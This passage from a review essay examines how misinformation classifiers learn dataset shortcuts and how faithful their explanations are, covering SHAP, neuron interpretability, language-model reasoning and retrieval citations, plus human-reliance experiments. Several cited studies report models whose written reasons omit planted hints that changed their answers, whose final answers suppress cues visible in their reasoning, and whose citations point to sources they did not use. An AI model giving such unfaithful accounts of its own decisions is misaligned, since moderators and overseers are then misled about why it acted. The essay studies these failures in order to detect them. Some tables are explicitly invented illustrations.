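A news event can also serve as a shortcut. Wu and Hooi (2022) examined three collections of Twitter posts in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*. Researchers often build such collections by picking a fact-checked event and searching for posts that contain its keywords. In Twitter15, 80 posts report the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 have the label "true", and 78 contain "paul walker". A random split puts some of these posts in the training data and others in the test data, so a model can classify the test posts correctly by associating the name with the label "true". Some posts appear word for word in both the training and test data.

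Wu and Hooi ran eight models 20 times each, first with random splits and then with no event in both the training and test data. Four of the models use the text of the posts, and the other four mainly use how posts spread between users. There are four about equally common labels (true, false, unverified and not a rumour), so guessing would give about 25%. The table shows the range across the eight models:

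| Dataset | Accuracy, events shared | Accuracy, new events |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

Accuracy fell by more than 40 points on Twitter15 and Twitter16 and by more than 20 on PHEME. The fall may be smaller on PHEME because its annotators judged each post separately, whereas Twitter15 and Twitter16 give every post about an event the same label. Some of the loss would occur even without shortcuts, because a text-only model cannot check claims about an unfamiliar event. But platforms face new events every day, so they should expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

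Wu and Hooi's remedy is to look up other posts by the same account and add a summary of their style to the model's input. This raised accuracy on new events by an average of 14.18% over the best competitor. Zhou and colleagues treated this kind of information as the flaw. Such information can help estimate how reliable an account is, but a user can't learn from it what is wrong with a particular post.

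Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, studied shortcuts other than publishers and events. They tested seven detectors on 16 benchmarks, two of which they built by turning answers to factual questions into true and false statements. In one group of tests, they picked training texts so that an irrelevant property matched the label. For example, most misinformation was negative in tone and most real news was positive. The test texts had the opposite pairing. On PHEME, this lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, from 89.7% to 31.0%. On a dataset of vaccine posts, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 90.2%, and on GossipCop it rose from 47.6% to 57.1%. Many of these test sets seem to have been small, since the scores are often simple fractions such as 26 out of 29.

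In a second group of tests, a Llama 3 model rewrote the texts, for instance in simple or complex words, and the researchers again reversed the pairing between training and test. These are average accuracies over the 16 benchmarks:

| Detector | Original texts | Word choice reversed | Sentiment reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| DeBERTa | 80.2% | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| CATCH, designed to resist bias | 78.2% | 16.1% | 17.0% |
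| Llama 3, prompted without training | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.6% |
| Mistral, prompted without training | 53.9% | 54.3% | 51.9% |

The trained detectors scored far below chance here, so they had learned the planted property and almost nothing else. The prompted models' scores barely changed, but they were not much better than chance to begin with. Both prompted models are small and now old, and a current model would probably do better.

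Wan and colleagues planted these shortcuts on purpose, so the 7% figure does not predict how BERT would perform on a platform, but it indicates how readily a model learns whatever separates the labels most easily. None of the seven detectors was inherently interpretable, and there is little reason to expect that an interpretable one would have avoided the shortcuts. Logistic regression would presumably have given large weights to the simple words or the complex ones, but a developer could have seen those weights.

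### Would SHAP have found the publishers' names?

Bašić and colleagues tested whether a post-hoc explanation reveals a shortcut as clearly as an interpretable model does. A SHAP explanation of DistilBERT is hard to check because nobody has a list of what DistilBERT relies on. They therefore also applied SHAP to their logistic regression model, whose weights anyone can look up. The model had 30,000 features, each one to three words long. They averaged the size of each feature's SHAP values over the dataset, then compared the 50 features with the highest averages to the 50 with the largest weights.

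Only 18 features were on both lists. The features with the largest weights included many names of news outlets, which is direct evidence of the publisher shortcut. "Tass", the Russian news agency, had the third-largest weight but came 30th in the SHAP list. "Ap" (7th by weight), "natural news" (9th), "breitbart" (30th) and "cnn" (43rd) were missing from the SHAP list, as were four other outlet names. Of the 32 features found only in the SHAP list, 20 were function words or combinations of them, including "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight.

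Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP fails to capture the source bias and might not suit text at all. The evidence does not quite support this. With independent features, SHAP multiplies a linear model's weight by the feature's distance from its average, so the two lists measure different things. Suppose an outlet's name has a weight of 5 and appears in 1% of articles, with a value of 0.2 there. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.1 in half the articles and 0.3 in the other half.

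| Feature | SHAP value in an article that names the outlet | Average size over all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's name | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| "the" | 0.05 or −0.05 | 0.05 |

SHAP would rank the outlet's name far above "the" in every article where the name mattered, but the average would rank the name lower because it is rare. This could account for some or all of the mismatch. The same formula explains how a word can be the top contributor towards "reliable" in one article and towards "unreliable" in another, which they observed and called impossible for logistic regression. A word pushes the score one way when an article uses it more than average and the opposite way when an article uses it less.

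The study is still a good reason to distrust summary charts like those Patel and colleagues used for COVID-19 claims. A developer who looked only at the SHAP averages would have missed most of the outlet names, while three of them appeared in the top ten on the list of weights.

For DistilBERT, Bašić and colleagues inspected several dozen individual explanations by eye. Function words were again prominent, and in one article 10 of the 20 highest-scoring features were punctuation marks. In a report on figure skating, "skating" counted towards "unreliable" in the title and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. They think it unlikely that the classifier treated the word so differently in such similar contexts. They may be right, but a transformer can treat the same word differently in each place, and they did not test whether this one did by deleting each occurrence.

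An interpretable model can also help test a dataset, even if the platform never deploys the model. Zhou and colleagues recommend training a simple word-count model on every new dataset. On Reddit posts, theirs reached 86.91%, slightly more than the 86.44% reported for a BERT-based model. On FakeNewsNet, it reached about 78% using only titles, compared with 81% for a BERT-based model that also used the articles. Its largest weights for "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner".

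Rudin could reasonably ask why anyone needs BERT for such data. Zhou and colleagues take the small gap as a warning that the labels depend on vocabulary. Both readings can be correct, since a strong shortcut makes a simple model accurate for reasons that are visibly wrong. The simple model exposes a shortcut in the dataset, but a transformer trained on the same articles might rely on a different one that word counts cannot express.

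Developers who find a shortcut still have to remove it, and deleting outlet names from the articles is not enough. According to earlier work by Bozarth and Budak, cited by Bašić and colleagues, classifiers can still recognise a site by its writing style. Testing on new publishers measures how much accuracy depends on the shortcut, which no list of weights or attributions does. The test needs no explanation method, but somebody has to suspect the publishers before running it, and a readable weight on "tass" can quickly raise that suspicion.

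### What pretraining adds

Defenders of black boxes can reply that word counts miss meaning. "The vaccine prevents measles and does not cause autism" has nearly the same words as "The vaccine causes autism and does not prevent measles". A model that counts single words can hardly tell them apart, and one that counts short phrases can distinguish them only crudely. Pretraining helps a transformer represent such differences much better, so its advantage should be largest where the wording is subtle.

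This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it directly. The closest evidence is RoBERTa's remaining lead on new publishers, which was 3.2 points for titles and 0.9 for full articles. When Zhou and colleagues instead classified each publisher by the majority prediction across its articles, RoBERTa's lead with titles was larger (87.8% against 79.3%), though both figures varied a lot between splits. Telling two sentences apart also does not show which one is true, as Schuster and colleagues found when they added and deleted negations in news articles.

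Larger models encode more facts, which may matter more than sensitivity to wording. Kishi and colleagues used a small Llama 3.1 model to classify articles without training it on fake news. Its F1 was 0.667 on a Kaggle dataset, 0.604 on FakeNewsNet and 0.851 on ISOT. On each dataset, it scored higher than BERT models trained on either of the other two, though its pretraining data may have included some of these public articles.

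A developer can use a pretrained model's knowledge and still produce a readable verdict. PASTEL, which transferred between datasets better than RoBERTa, combines a pretrained model's answers using weights that readers can inspect. For text, developers are therefore often choosing which part of the system to leave as a black box. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests have no hidden part, but nobody has built a comparable model for misinformation that works whatever the topic.

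### Reading the neurons of an ordinary network

Another reply to Rudin is that ordinary networks may be more readable than she assumes. Each transformer block computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called neurons, for every token. Researchers found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to untangle those concepts.

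Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field misread this evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly one defines a job.

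Other researchers have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

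A sensible label for a neuron is still a post-hoc explanation and needs testing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues therefore checked whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay. Given a description, a second model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the original model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

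The neurons that remain are still far too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At 20 seconds per neuron, a person would need about 1,600 hours to read the neurons needed for a single token in the largest model.

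*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports sharper criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole networks and towards more immediate safety work.

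Neurons could be useful to a developer long before anyone can understand a whole network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours introduced by the training.

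A developer could try the same comparison on a misinformation classifier fine-tuned on ISOT. If a few neurons respond to Reuters' style, switching them off should lower accuracy on ISOT much more than on other datasets. None of these studies ran that experiment, and it might not detect a classifier's reliance on the style if thousands of neurons were involved. But unlike the deletion tests for LIME and SHAP, it would leave the articles intact.

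## Reasons written by language models

A moderator may struggle with neurons or word scores but can read a sentence, and a language model will write one for any verdict. How much that sentence reveals about the verdict depends on when the model wrote it and what information it had. Developers use four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Can the reasons affect the verdict? | What they are evidence about |
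|---|---|---|
| A second model explains a classifier's verdict | No, they are post-hoc | The claim, or the classifier if the second model receives its attributions |
| One model gives a verdict, then reasons | No, they are post-hoc | Mainly the claim |
| One model writes reasons, then a verdict | Yes, they are part of the computation | The claim and, if faithful, the model |
| A system retrieves sources and cites them | The sources can, but the system may add the citations afterwards | The claim, and the model only if the verdict depended on the source |

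The first arrangement produced the medically sound but unfaithful explanation of the hot-water post in the first section. A developer can give the second model the classifier's attributions, but that model may misreport them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models to turn SHAP values into plain-language explanations of refused loans and similar decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a feature's influence right 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the model presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. Students who had never failed a class read that their record showed "challenges in the past". The study used tabular data, but a model explaining why a post was flagged could similarly cite a phrase that had lowered the post's score. Even if a model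 reported the SHAP values perfectly, its explanation would still have SHAP's faults, such as the missing interaction in the garlic post.

Other systems receive a verdict and write a whole fact-checking article to fit it. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), supplying the verdict raised citation precision (the average correctness of the citations) from 0.051 to 0.210. A measure of how well the article matched professional fact-checkers' reasoning rose only from 0.298 to 0.311.

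Most language models write from left to right, so reasons that come after a verdict cannot have influenced it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a moderation experiment in which the model decides first and is then prompted again for a brief explanation and word-for-word quotes from the policy. A program can check that the quotes appear in the policy, but this does not show that the quoted rule led to the decision.

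In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model instead reasons about a post before labeling it. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) states that such reasoning "can naturally be regarded as a form of explanation". That conclusion is premature, because the model may have effectively settled on a verdict before it began writing. *FaithLens* (2025), a paper on checking claims against documents, reports that asking models to explain first had little or no effect on their results.

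### Three tests on one post

Suppose a model receives the hot-water post and must write a reason and then a verdict. Its output varies from run to run, so a tester runs each version 20 times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this variation one of its objections to existing faithfulness tests, which often treat a single run as conclusive. The counts here are invented:

| Version | Verdicts of "not misleading" |
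|---|---|
| Original post | 1 of 20 |
| With the line "The author is a verified doctor" | 13 of 20 |
| With that line, but the tester rewrites the model's reason | 2 of 20 |
| With that line, and the post adds "so you can skip the vaccine" | 12 of 20 |

The line about the doctor is a planted cue. It changes about 12 verdicts, since one of the 13 would have been "not misleading" anyway. If only 3 of the 13 reasons mention the doctor and the other 10 state that drinking water is harmless, at least 9 of those 10 omit what changed the verdict.

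In the third version, the tester replaces "drinking water is harmless" with "drinking water does not remove a virus" and lets the model finish. The verdict nearly always changes, so the written reason affects it. The reason is still an unfaithful account of how the model reached its verdict, because it leaves out the line that led the model to write it.

The last version tests a prediction based on the stated reason. If the model passed the post because drinking water is harmless, it should flag it once the post tells people to skip a vaccine. It usually doesn't, so a moderator who relied on the stated reason would mispredict the model's behaviour.

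### How often do models admit to a planted cue?

Researchers showed in 2023 that language models' written reasoning often omits cues that influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in only 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice exam questions. The hints pointed to a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

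These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on how acknowledgements are identified. For the professor hint, one automated judge found acknowledgements in 53.9% of cases, and a second procedure, which began with a keyword search, found them in 97.3%.

Young also compared the models' private reasoning with the answers users see. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. However, a final answer might omit the hint just because it is short, and a keyword search also counts reasoning that merely repeats the prompt. Either way, a platform that shows moderators only the final answer withholds the text where a cue is most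 likely to appear.

### Changing the reasons or the verdict

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) tested how reasons and verdicts affect each other in fact-checking, using 500 real claims with evidence supplied. The test used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which can fill in the words of its output in any order. This let Devasier fix the verdict and have the model write the reasons, or fix the reasons and have it write the verdict.

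When Devasier set LLaDA's verdict to a wrong one, the model wrote reasons supporting that verdict in 56% of cases and reasons supporting the correct verdict in the other 44%. Devasier then gave LLaDA all these reasons, with words such as "true" and "false" hidden, and let it choose the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when the reasons came from human annotators. A model that always followed the supplied reasons would have scored about 44%, so LLaDA followed them often but not always.

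Without intervention, however, LLaDA's verdict was fixed within the first few steps, even when the model was prompted to give reasons first. Delaying the verdict until 90% of the reasoning was in place lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the reasons overturned correct verdicts. An editing test can therefore show that changing the reasons changes the verdict without showing that the model normally bases its verdict on them. LLaDA is also an unusual model. Reversing the order of reasons and verdict changed accuracy by less than three percentage points in the study's two conventional models, raising it in one and lowering it in the other.

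### Can reasons predict what the model will do next?

The most favourable evidence for written reasons comes from prediction tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases concerning health, income and moral dilemmas. Other models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, once without the stated reason and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reason delivers:

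(accuracy with reason − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reason raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the reasons carry some information about the particular model, since the other models would also have general knowledge of the task.

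Between 5% and 15% of the reasons misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model swerved the car into the men.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design with human participants as well as models, which is closer to a moderator's situation.

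These tests vary features that researchers chose in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters. Few testers would think to plant a cue like that. The researchers also warn that tests with planted cues may overstate how much a method improves models' explanations of themselves. They cite a method that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Their own attempt to train models to write better explanations had mixed results.

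### Checking the sources a system cites

Some misinformation classifiers offer retrieved material without written reasons. *EMIF* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, selects user comments and news reports that conflict with an article. Newer systems have a language model read sources and write a verdict that cites them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to write it. A system that writes its answer first and then searches for support can produce correct citations but not faithful ones.

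Readers can check whether a source supports what the model wrote by reading the source, but finding out whether the model's verdict depended on it requires an experiment. The simplest is to give the model the claim with no evidence, as *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) does to estimate how much a model relies on memory. If the verdict is the same with and without the source, the model did not need the source, though it may still have used it.

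Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, remove the sentences that the model cited and ask again. A model that relies on its evidence should switch to "not enough information", so its accuracy, measured against the original labels, should fall to zero. The table shows accuracy with all the evidence and the share of that accuracy left after the first removal:

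| Model | Accuracy on FEVER | Share left | Accuracy on Check-COVID | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 88.6% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 79.9% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 83.1% | 55% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 87.9% | 91% |
| Llama, trained to abstain | 95.7% | 1% | 88.9% | 7% |

The fine-tuned Llama cites evidence for verdicts that it would mostly have given without that evidence. This may be partly because its training included no claims labelled "not enough information". But even after four rounds of removing evidence, it still judged about 86% of FEVER claims correctly, so it must have been using memory, the wording of the claims or whatever evidence remained. The first removal is a less conclusive test for the other models, because another sentence in the same document may support the claim equally well.

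To produce the last row, Deng and colleagues trained Llama on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without. When the evidence was missing, the correct output was "not enough information". They report that this does not reduce accuracy, which holds on FEVER and Check-COVID, but on a set of climate claims this model scored 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) changes a fact in the retrieved passages instead of deleting it. If every passage gives a wrong year and the model still answers with the original one, the answer came from memory. On general knowledge questions, this happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the test could decide, depending on the model. Within one model family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. If the trend continues,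 today's much larger models may rely on memory more often. In the four larger models tested, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

Automated support checkers did no better than chance at identifying those answers. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to choose citations that agree with what they have already written. That would explain the failure in ordinary use, but in this experiment the cited passage gave a different value from the answer, which an accurate checker should have detected.

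Models can also cite a passage because it shares words with the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage that it had not cited, then asked the question again. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to the altered passage in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases, although the original source was still available. On a set based on web pages, it did so in 2.9%. Three search agents trained to find correct answers did no better overall. These figures measure how often planted words attract a citation, and the share of citations that are unfaithful in normal use may differ.

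Using a similar test, Wallat and colleagues earlier estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan show why such tests need a control. In one version of their test, models cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but they had cited that passage every time before it was altered.

### When an unfaithful reason still helps

A moderator deciding about the hot-water post needs to know whether the advice is false. The reason "Drinking water does not remove a virus from the throat" is useful even if the model was reacting to exclamation marks, because the moderator can look it up. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AI in general, proposing that experts verify a system's outputs against established knowledge instead of asking for explanations of its workings.

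This defence works if the reason makes a specific claim, the moderator has the time and sources to check it, and the claim would settle the question if true. "The quoted minister left office in 2019" may meet these conditions, but "The post uses manipulative framing" does not. A citation saves time only if it leads to the supporting passage, so a misplaced one can waste the minute a moderator has for checking.

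Checking the facts in a justification also doesn't catch errors in inference. In Devasier's test of wrong verdicts, 37% of the model's justifications contained logical errors and 13% contained invented facts. One claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda, but the model labelled the claim true. A moderator who confirmed that fact but missed the difference between "never listed" and "removed" would have approved a false claim.

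A moderator who finds a flaw in a model's explanation, though, has good reason to distrust the verdict. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, reports flawed explanations for 91.2% of wrong verdicts and 8.8% of correct ones. Because the two figures add up to exactly 100%, they may instead describe how the flawed explanations divide between wrong and correct verdicts, but the conclusion holds on either reading. Experiments with people are needed to measure how often readers notice such flaws.

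Checking a classifier's written reasons does not show how it reaches its decisions. Suppose it flags dubious posts from one party and ignores equally dubious posts from another. Every reason it writes could be true and every citation correct, so an auditor who checked them would find nothing wrong. To discover the bias, the auditor would have to test the classifier itself, for example by swapping the parties' names in the posts and running it again.

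## Experiments on whether explanations make people trust the right answers

People use word scores, named concepts and written reasons to decide whether to accept or reject a classifier's verdict. They might find a faithful explanation too confusing to use, or make a mistake because of an unfaithful one. Deletion tests cannot detect either problem, so researchers show people explanations and record their decisions.

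### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

Suppose two groups each judge 100 posts with the help of a classifier that is right about 75 of them. One group sees only the verdicts. The other also sees a fluent paragraph defending each verdict. These numbers are invented:

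| | Verdicts only | Verdicts with fluent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 22 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 75 |

The explanations raise agreement with the classifier from 70% to 94%, and the group that sees them would probably report more trust in it. But both groups make the same number of correct decisions, because the explanations make people more willing to accept the classifier's advice whether it is right or wrong.

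The outcome is much worse if most of the advice is wrong. The platform imagined in the first section flags 9,000 misleading posts and 49,500 harmless ones a day. If its moderators accepted right and wrong flags at the rates in the table, they would decide 63% of flagged posts correctly without explanations and 25% with them. Real moderators would probably grow suspicious of a classifier that was wrong so often. Still, an experiment in which most of the advice is right is weak evidence of how explanations would work when most flags are false alarms.

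Agreement also overstates reliance, because a person may have reached the same answer alone. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. Overreliance is then the share of wrong advice that people switch to, and underreliance is the share of correct advice that they reject. In their study, doctors accepted 26% of an AI system's wrong diagnoses when their trust in the system was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

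Trust is a belief, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) argue that trust should match how well the system performs, and that higher trust is not desirable in itself. They asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI system's predictions about skin lesions. Participants hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and estimating its accuracy, so a trust questionnaire may not measure what its designers intended.

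### Ideal explanations from a simulated classifier

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, tested explanations on 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Each person judged eight news items about the environment, crime or gender, all taken from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. They first rated an item's truthfulness from 0 to 100%, then saw the system's rating and could change their own. Each participant used one of three interfaces:

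- The basic version showed the article, its source and date, and the system's rating.
- The highlights version added a readability grade and coloured the passages that were worth checking or emotionally charged.
- The free-text version added a short written explanation to the basic version.

The researchers simulated the system by choosing its ratings, marking the highlights by hand, and using written explanations from human fact-checking. The experiment therefore tests what explanations could achieve at their best, and a real classifier's explanations might do worse.

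Two of the eight ratings were deliberately wrong. One presented a true item as fake and the other presented a fake item as true. Schmitt and colleagues picked clear-cut items for this, to make the errors easier to notice. These are the accuracies over all eight items:

| | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Journalists | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| The system | 0.75 | |

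The crowdworkers improved significantly and ended up more accurate than the system. The journalists' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These averages combine all three interfaces, including the one without explanations, so they show that advice helped the crowdworkers but not how much the explanations contributed.

The evidence on individual interfaces is weaker. Schmitt and colleagues found that journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers when both used the interface with highlights (p = 0.02), but not when both used the basic version (p = 0.06) or the one with free-text explanations (p = 0.32). They conclude that free-text explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. That may be true, but only 7 to 10 journalists used each interface, so the comparison could have missed even a fairly large difference.

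To study what they call blind trust, they measured how far each person moved towards the system's rating:

AI preference = (R₁ − R₀) / (R_AI − R₀), limited to values between 0 and 1

R₀ is the person's first rating, R₁ is their revised rating and R_AI is the system's rating. Someone who starts at 80%, sees a system rating of 20% and moves to 50% scores 0.5. Someone whose first rating already matches the system's, and who keeps it, scores 1, so high scores can come from prior agreement as well as from persuasion.

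Both groups followed the system's two wrong ratings significantly less than the right ones, so neither trusted it completely blindly. Journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did. Even so, seeing the system's output made both groups less accurate on the items it had rated wrongly and more accurate on the others.

Schmitt and colleagues report these results for crowdworkers and journalists but don't break them down by interface. They blame free-text explanations for overreliance, especially among crowdworkers, but without that breakdown, the wrong rating alone could have misled people. Crowdworkers reported more trust with free text than with the basic version, but the same was true of highlights.

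Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, give the same recruitment numbers and several identical test statistics, so they appear to have reanalysed the same experiment, and the paper should not count as a replication. In the new analysis, median accuracy was highest with free-text explanations, but accuracy also varied more from person to person, so the explanations evidently helped some people much more than others. People wanted explanations whether or not these improved their judgment. Of those with the basic version, 20.3% asked for more information about how the system reached its ratings, compared with 10.0% for highlights and 8.3% for free text.

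### Explanations that lowered agreement

Real classifiers produce less polished explanations. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained four neural and tree-based classifiers on claims from Snopes and related web articles, and averaged their predictions to create an assistant. They then asked crowdworkers to find 12 true stories to share from a queue where half the stories were fake. They arranged the queue so that the assistant was wrong about one story in four. After they removed inattentive participants, 201 people remained.

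One group had no assistant, and another saw its verdicts and confidence without explanations. The other three groups also saw a heatmap of important words, scores for the importance of related articles and their sources, or both. At the end, participants estimated how often the assistant had been right:

| Explanation | Agreement with the assistant | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.70 | 53.1% |
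| Word heatmaps | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Article and source scores | about 0.70 | 58.7% |
| Both | about 0.70 | 50.4% |

The assistant's accuracy was 75%, so every group underestimated it, and the group with word heatmaps did so most. Mohseni and colleagues interpret the drop in agreement as a sensible adjustment, because these participants had realised that the assistant relied on keywords. Participants' comments support the claim about keywords, which 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned when describing how the assistant worked, compared with 17.9% of those who saw no explanation.

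These results do not show that reliance was appropriate. If people had rejected every wrong verdict and accepted every right one, agreement would have been 0.75. With agreement at 0.51, a group that rejected every wrong verdict would also have rejected about a third of the right ones. Some of the shortfall may be due to inattention, because participants had to click to see a verdict and the measure counts only stories where they did. Mohseni and colleagues do not report agreement separately for right and wrong verdicts, so the amount of overreliance in each group is unknown.

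Learning that a classifier reacts to keywords gives people a reason to doubt it in general but does not tell them which of its verdicts are wrong. Participants in the heatmap group correctly guessed the assistant's next verdict 54.7% of the time, barely above chance. The group with every kind of explanation reached 62.2%, but no group guessed significantly better than the one without explanations.

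Explanations did little to increase the share of true stories among those people shared. The share was 75.1% for people who had all the explanations and 68.4% for people with no assistance, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The group with explanations did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the verdicts.

A more recent experiment also found lower agreement. Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, showed 344 people an online discussion about new vaccine technology. The system had labelled two of the six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the labels. A second could click "Read more" to find out which features of the comment had led to the label, and a third also saw a confidence score. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and these are the medians:

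| | Label only | Explanation | Explanation and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Trust | 5.17 | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Agreement with the labels | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Agreement fell by a statistically significant amount with both kinds of explanation, but the fall in trust is less certain. The paper's text reports a significant difference in trust between the first two groups, while its table gives a corrected p-value of 0.14. Either way, the explanations did not raise trust, and people did not find the system easier to understand.

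Bezzaoui and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have overloaded people or made them more critical. These possibilities have opposite implications for a platform, but the experiment can't show which is correct because it didn't score whether people were right to agree with the labels. The explanations made people's judgments worse if both labels were correct, but some of the extra doubt was useful if one was wrong.

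### Convincing explanations for wrong verdicts

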